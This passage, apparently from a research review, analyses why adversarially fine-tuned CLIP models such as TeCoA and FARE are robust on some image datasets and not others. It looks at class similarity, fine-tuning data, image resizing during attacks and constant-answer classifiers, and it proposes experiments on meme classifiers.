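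TeCoA kept 81% of its clean accuracy on Caltech-256, which has more than 250 object categories. It kept 49% on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, and 48% on a set of 100 aircraft types. Caltech-256 has the most classes, so the number of classes can't explain the lower figure for cars. The classes in Caltech-256 are very different, whereas two car models may differ only in the grille. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.29 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", while a photograph of a car has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct model and 0.29 to another. An attack that lowers the similarity to the correct label by 0.02 in both cases, and leaves the other similarities unchanged, changes only the car's label.

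*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, describes theoretical work that also finds that robustness improves as the distance between classes grows. The relevant distance here is probably between embeddings, because classes that are well separated in pixels can still be easy to confuse. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured pixel distances in standard image datasets and found that, apart from a handful of noisy examples, the closest images from different classes were three to seven times the usual attack budget apart.

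### Distance from the fine-tuning data

TeCoA did badly on EuroSAT even without an attack, although the dataset has only ten classes. Satellite images look very different from ImageNet's photographs, and narrower fine-tuning data makes the problem worse. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for TeCoA fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, which has fewer images than ImageNet and only 200 classes. This version's clean accuracy was lower than that of the ImageNet version tested by Dong and colleagues, by 7% in relative terms on STL-10, 11% on CIFAR-10, 21% on textures, 24% on cars and 36% on satellite images. The two sets of results come from different studies, but *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures within about a point of Lu and colleagues' for cars, textures and satellite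 images.

If distance is the cause, fine-tuning on more varied images should help. Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet with class names (PMG-AFT), on ImageNet with captions, and on a million web images with their own captions (regularised AdvFLYP). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cars | Textures | Satellite | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
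| ImageNet, class names | 37.2 | 39.2 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 62.4 |
| ImageNet, captions | 34.3 | 49.7 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 11.1 | 65.0 |
| Web images, captions | 29.5 | 50.2 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 59.9 |

Each dataset responds differently. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement came with the captions, so the choice of photographs hardly mattered. On cars, captions and web images each added about five points. On pets, switching to web images lowered accuracy by five points, probably because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. (The captioned versions also have an extra regulariser, but it had little effect on average robustness.)

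Neither change helped with satellite images, perhaps because a random sample of the web contains too few of them. Even fine-tuning on clean web pairs, without attacks, lowered accuracy on EuroSAT from 38.3% to 34.6%, though it slightly improved the average over 14 datasets. More varied data therefore helps only where it includes images similar to the test images.

### Overfitting to ImageNet

Waseda and colleagues argue that training on class labels overfits CLIP to ImageNet's categories. In their tests at 4/255, TeCoA, which uses class labels, kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while QT-AFT, which uses captions, kept 19.6%. QT-AFT was more robust on the 16 other datasets. Changing only QT-AFT's text, from captions to class names, raised its accuracy on ImageNet to 26.9% but lowered it elsewhere.

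The categories are only part of the problem. Xing and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with AdvFLYP on ImageNet and on four sets of pictures that share some or all of its classes but look different. Under PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.4%, against 31.2% for AdvFLYP. It scored about the same as AdvFLYP on sketches (25.1% to 25.4%) and slightly worse on the other three sets. If PMG-AFT had overfitted only to the class names, it should have kept its lead wherever those names applied, so it must also have adapted to the look of ImageNet's photographs. Its clean accuracy fits this, since it beat the original CLIP by two points on ImageNet but fell behind it on all four variants.

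Waseda and colleagues also suggest that the best kind of text depends on the task. When they removed the nouns from the captions, robust accuracy on textures rose from 14.6% to 20.8%, although the average over all datasets fell. Captions full of adjectives might well help with textures, because those classes have names such as "striped". But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the texture sample seems to have had only 96 images. The paper describes test samples of 1,000 images, yet all 16 texture scores in the caption experiments are multiples of 1/96, to the precision given. The improvement would then amount to six images, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

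### Enlarged pictures and constant answers

Some differences between datasets may come from how researchers run the test. CLIP's encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images have to be enlarged first. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged image controls 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 in the original, and can do much more damage within the same perturbation budget.

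Whether an attack perturbs images before or after they are enlarged may explain a large disagreement between two evaluations of TeCoA. Dong and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both fine-tuned TeCoA on ImageNet with the same encoder and attacked it with PGD at 1/255. Their results agree to within 2.3 points on ten of the 13 datasets they share. The exceptions are CIFAR-10 (60.1% against 37.5%), CIFAR-100 (34.2% against 19.9%) and STL-10 (83.5% against 75.6%), which all have small images. The gap is smaller for STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96, than for the two CIFAR datasets, whose images are 32 by 32. This pattern is consistent with Dong and colleagues perturbing the original images and Xing and colleagues perturbing the enlarged ones. EuroSAT is a counterexample, because its images are 64 by 64 but the gap is only 1.2 points, though accuracy there was so low that a large gap had little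 room to appear.

The CIFAR-10 results also bear on the explanation for MAMI. CIFAR-10 images are among the poorest in the collection, yet TeCoA raised accuracy under attack by 37 points in one study and 50 in the other. Low resolution didn't stop adversarial training from working, at least against computed pixel changes.

A useless classifier can look robust on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. In the tests by Waseda and colleagues, FARE had 48.0% accuracy on PCAM both on clean images and under attack, with both encoder sizes. It almost certainly gave every image the same label, which no small perturbation could change. FARE narrowly beats TeCoA in average robustness when PCAM is included, but falls behind without it, at 20.7% against 21.8%.

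Lu and colleagues' method, UCAT, keeps the model's confidence as well as its predictions stable under attack. It was more robust than TeCoA on average but much less robust on PCAM (29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, against TeCoA's 46.8%) and EuroSAT (2.3% against 11.4%). They attribute this to both datasets being unlike CLIP's pretraining images, which leaves UCAT little reliable structure to preserve. That may be right, but TeCoA's accuracy on clean images was only 50.1% on PCAM, which is close to chance, and 16.1% on EuroSAT, which is not far above it. TeCoA's apparent advantage may come partly from giving nearly the same answer to every image.

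### An experiment to separate the causes

Ding and colleagues tested how the dataset affects robustness, using a method that would also work for memes. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately, in steps that preserved the labels, by smoothing MNIST's digits and pushing CIFAR-10's colours towards their extremes. They retrained the models at each step. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, but robust accuracy changed considerably.

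For memes, researchers could take FBHM, where the ensemble helped most, and make five versions of it, with image quality ranging from the original to very poor. They should reduce resolution and colour depth in separate series, since the two may have different effects. For each version, they would train an undefended UNITER, a contrastive model and a VILLA model, each from five random starts, for a total of 75 training runs per series. The ensemble and a useful control, the average of two undefended models, need no further training. Researchers would need to test every model both without an attack and under each attack.

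The proposed causes would leave different traces:

- **Image quality:** the defences' gains shrink steadily as the images get worse, until they resemble the losses on MAMI.
- **A weak starting point:** the gains grow as the undefended detector's clean score falls.
- **Chance:** the gains vary as much between random starts as between versions.

Poor images also make captions harder to read, so the researchers should run each test twice, once with the text recognition software and once with the original caption supplied separately. If a gain shrinks only when the software reads the caption, misread words are a likely cause. Retraining on a balanced selection of memes would test the effect of FBHM's unequal class sizes.

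The test set would have to be large enough to detect the gain. If two detectors classify 10% of memes differently, about 1,200 test memes give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.85 points, as on HarMeme, would take about 11,000 test memes, three times as many as HarMeme contains.

Researchers could run part of the experiment on CLIP without retraining it. They could shrink the photographs in a set such as Caltech-256 to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarge them again, and, in separate tests, attack them before and after enlargement. The classes and the model would stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from the resolution or from whether the attack came before or after enlargement.
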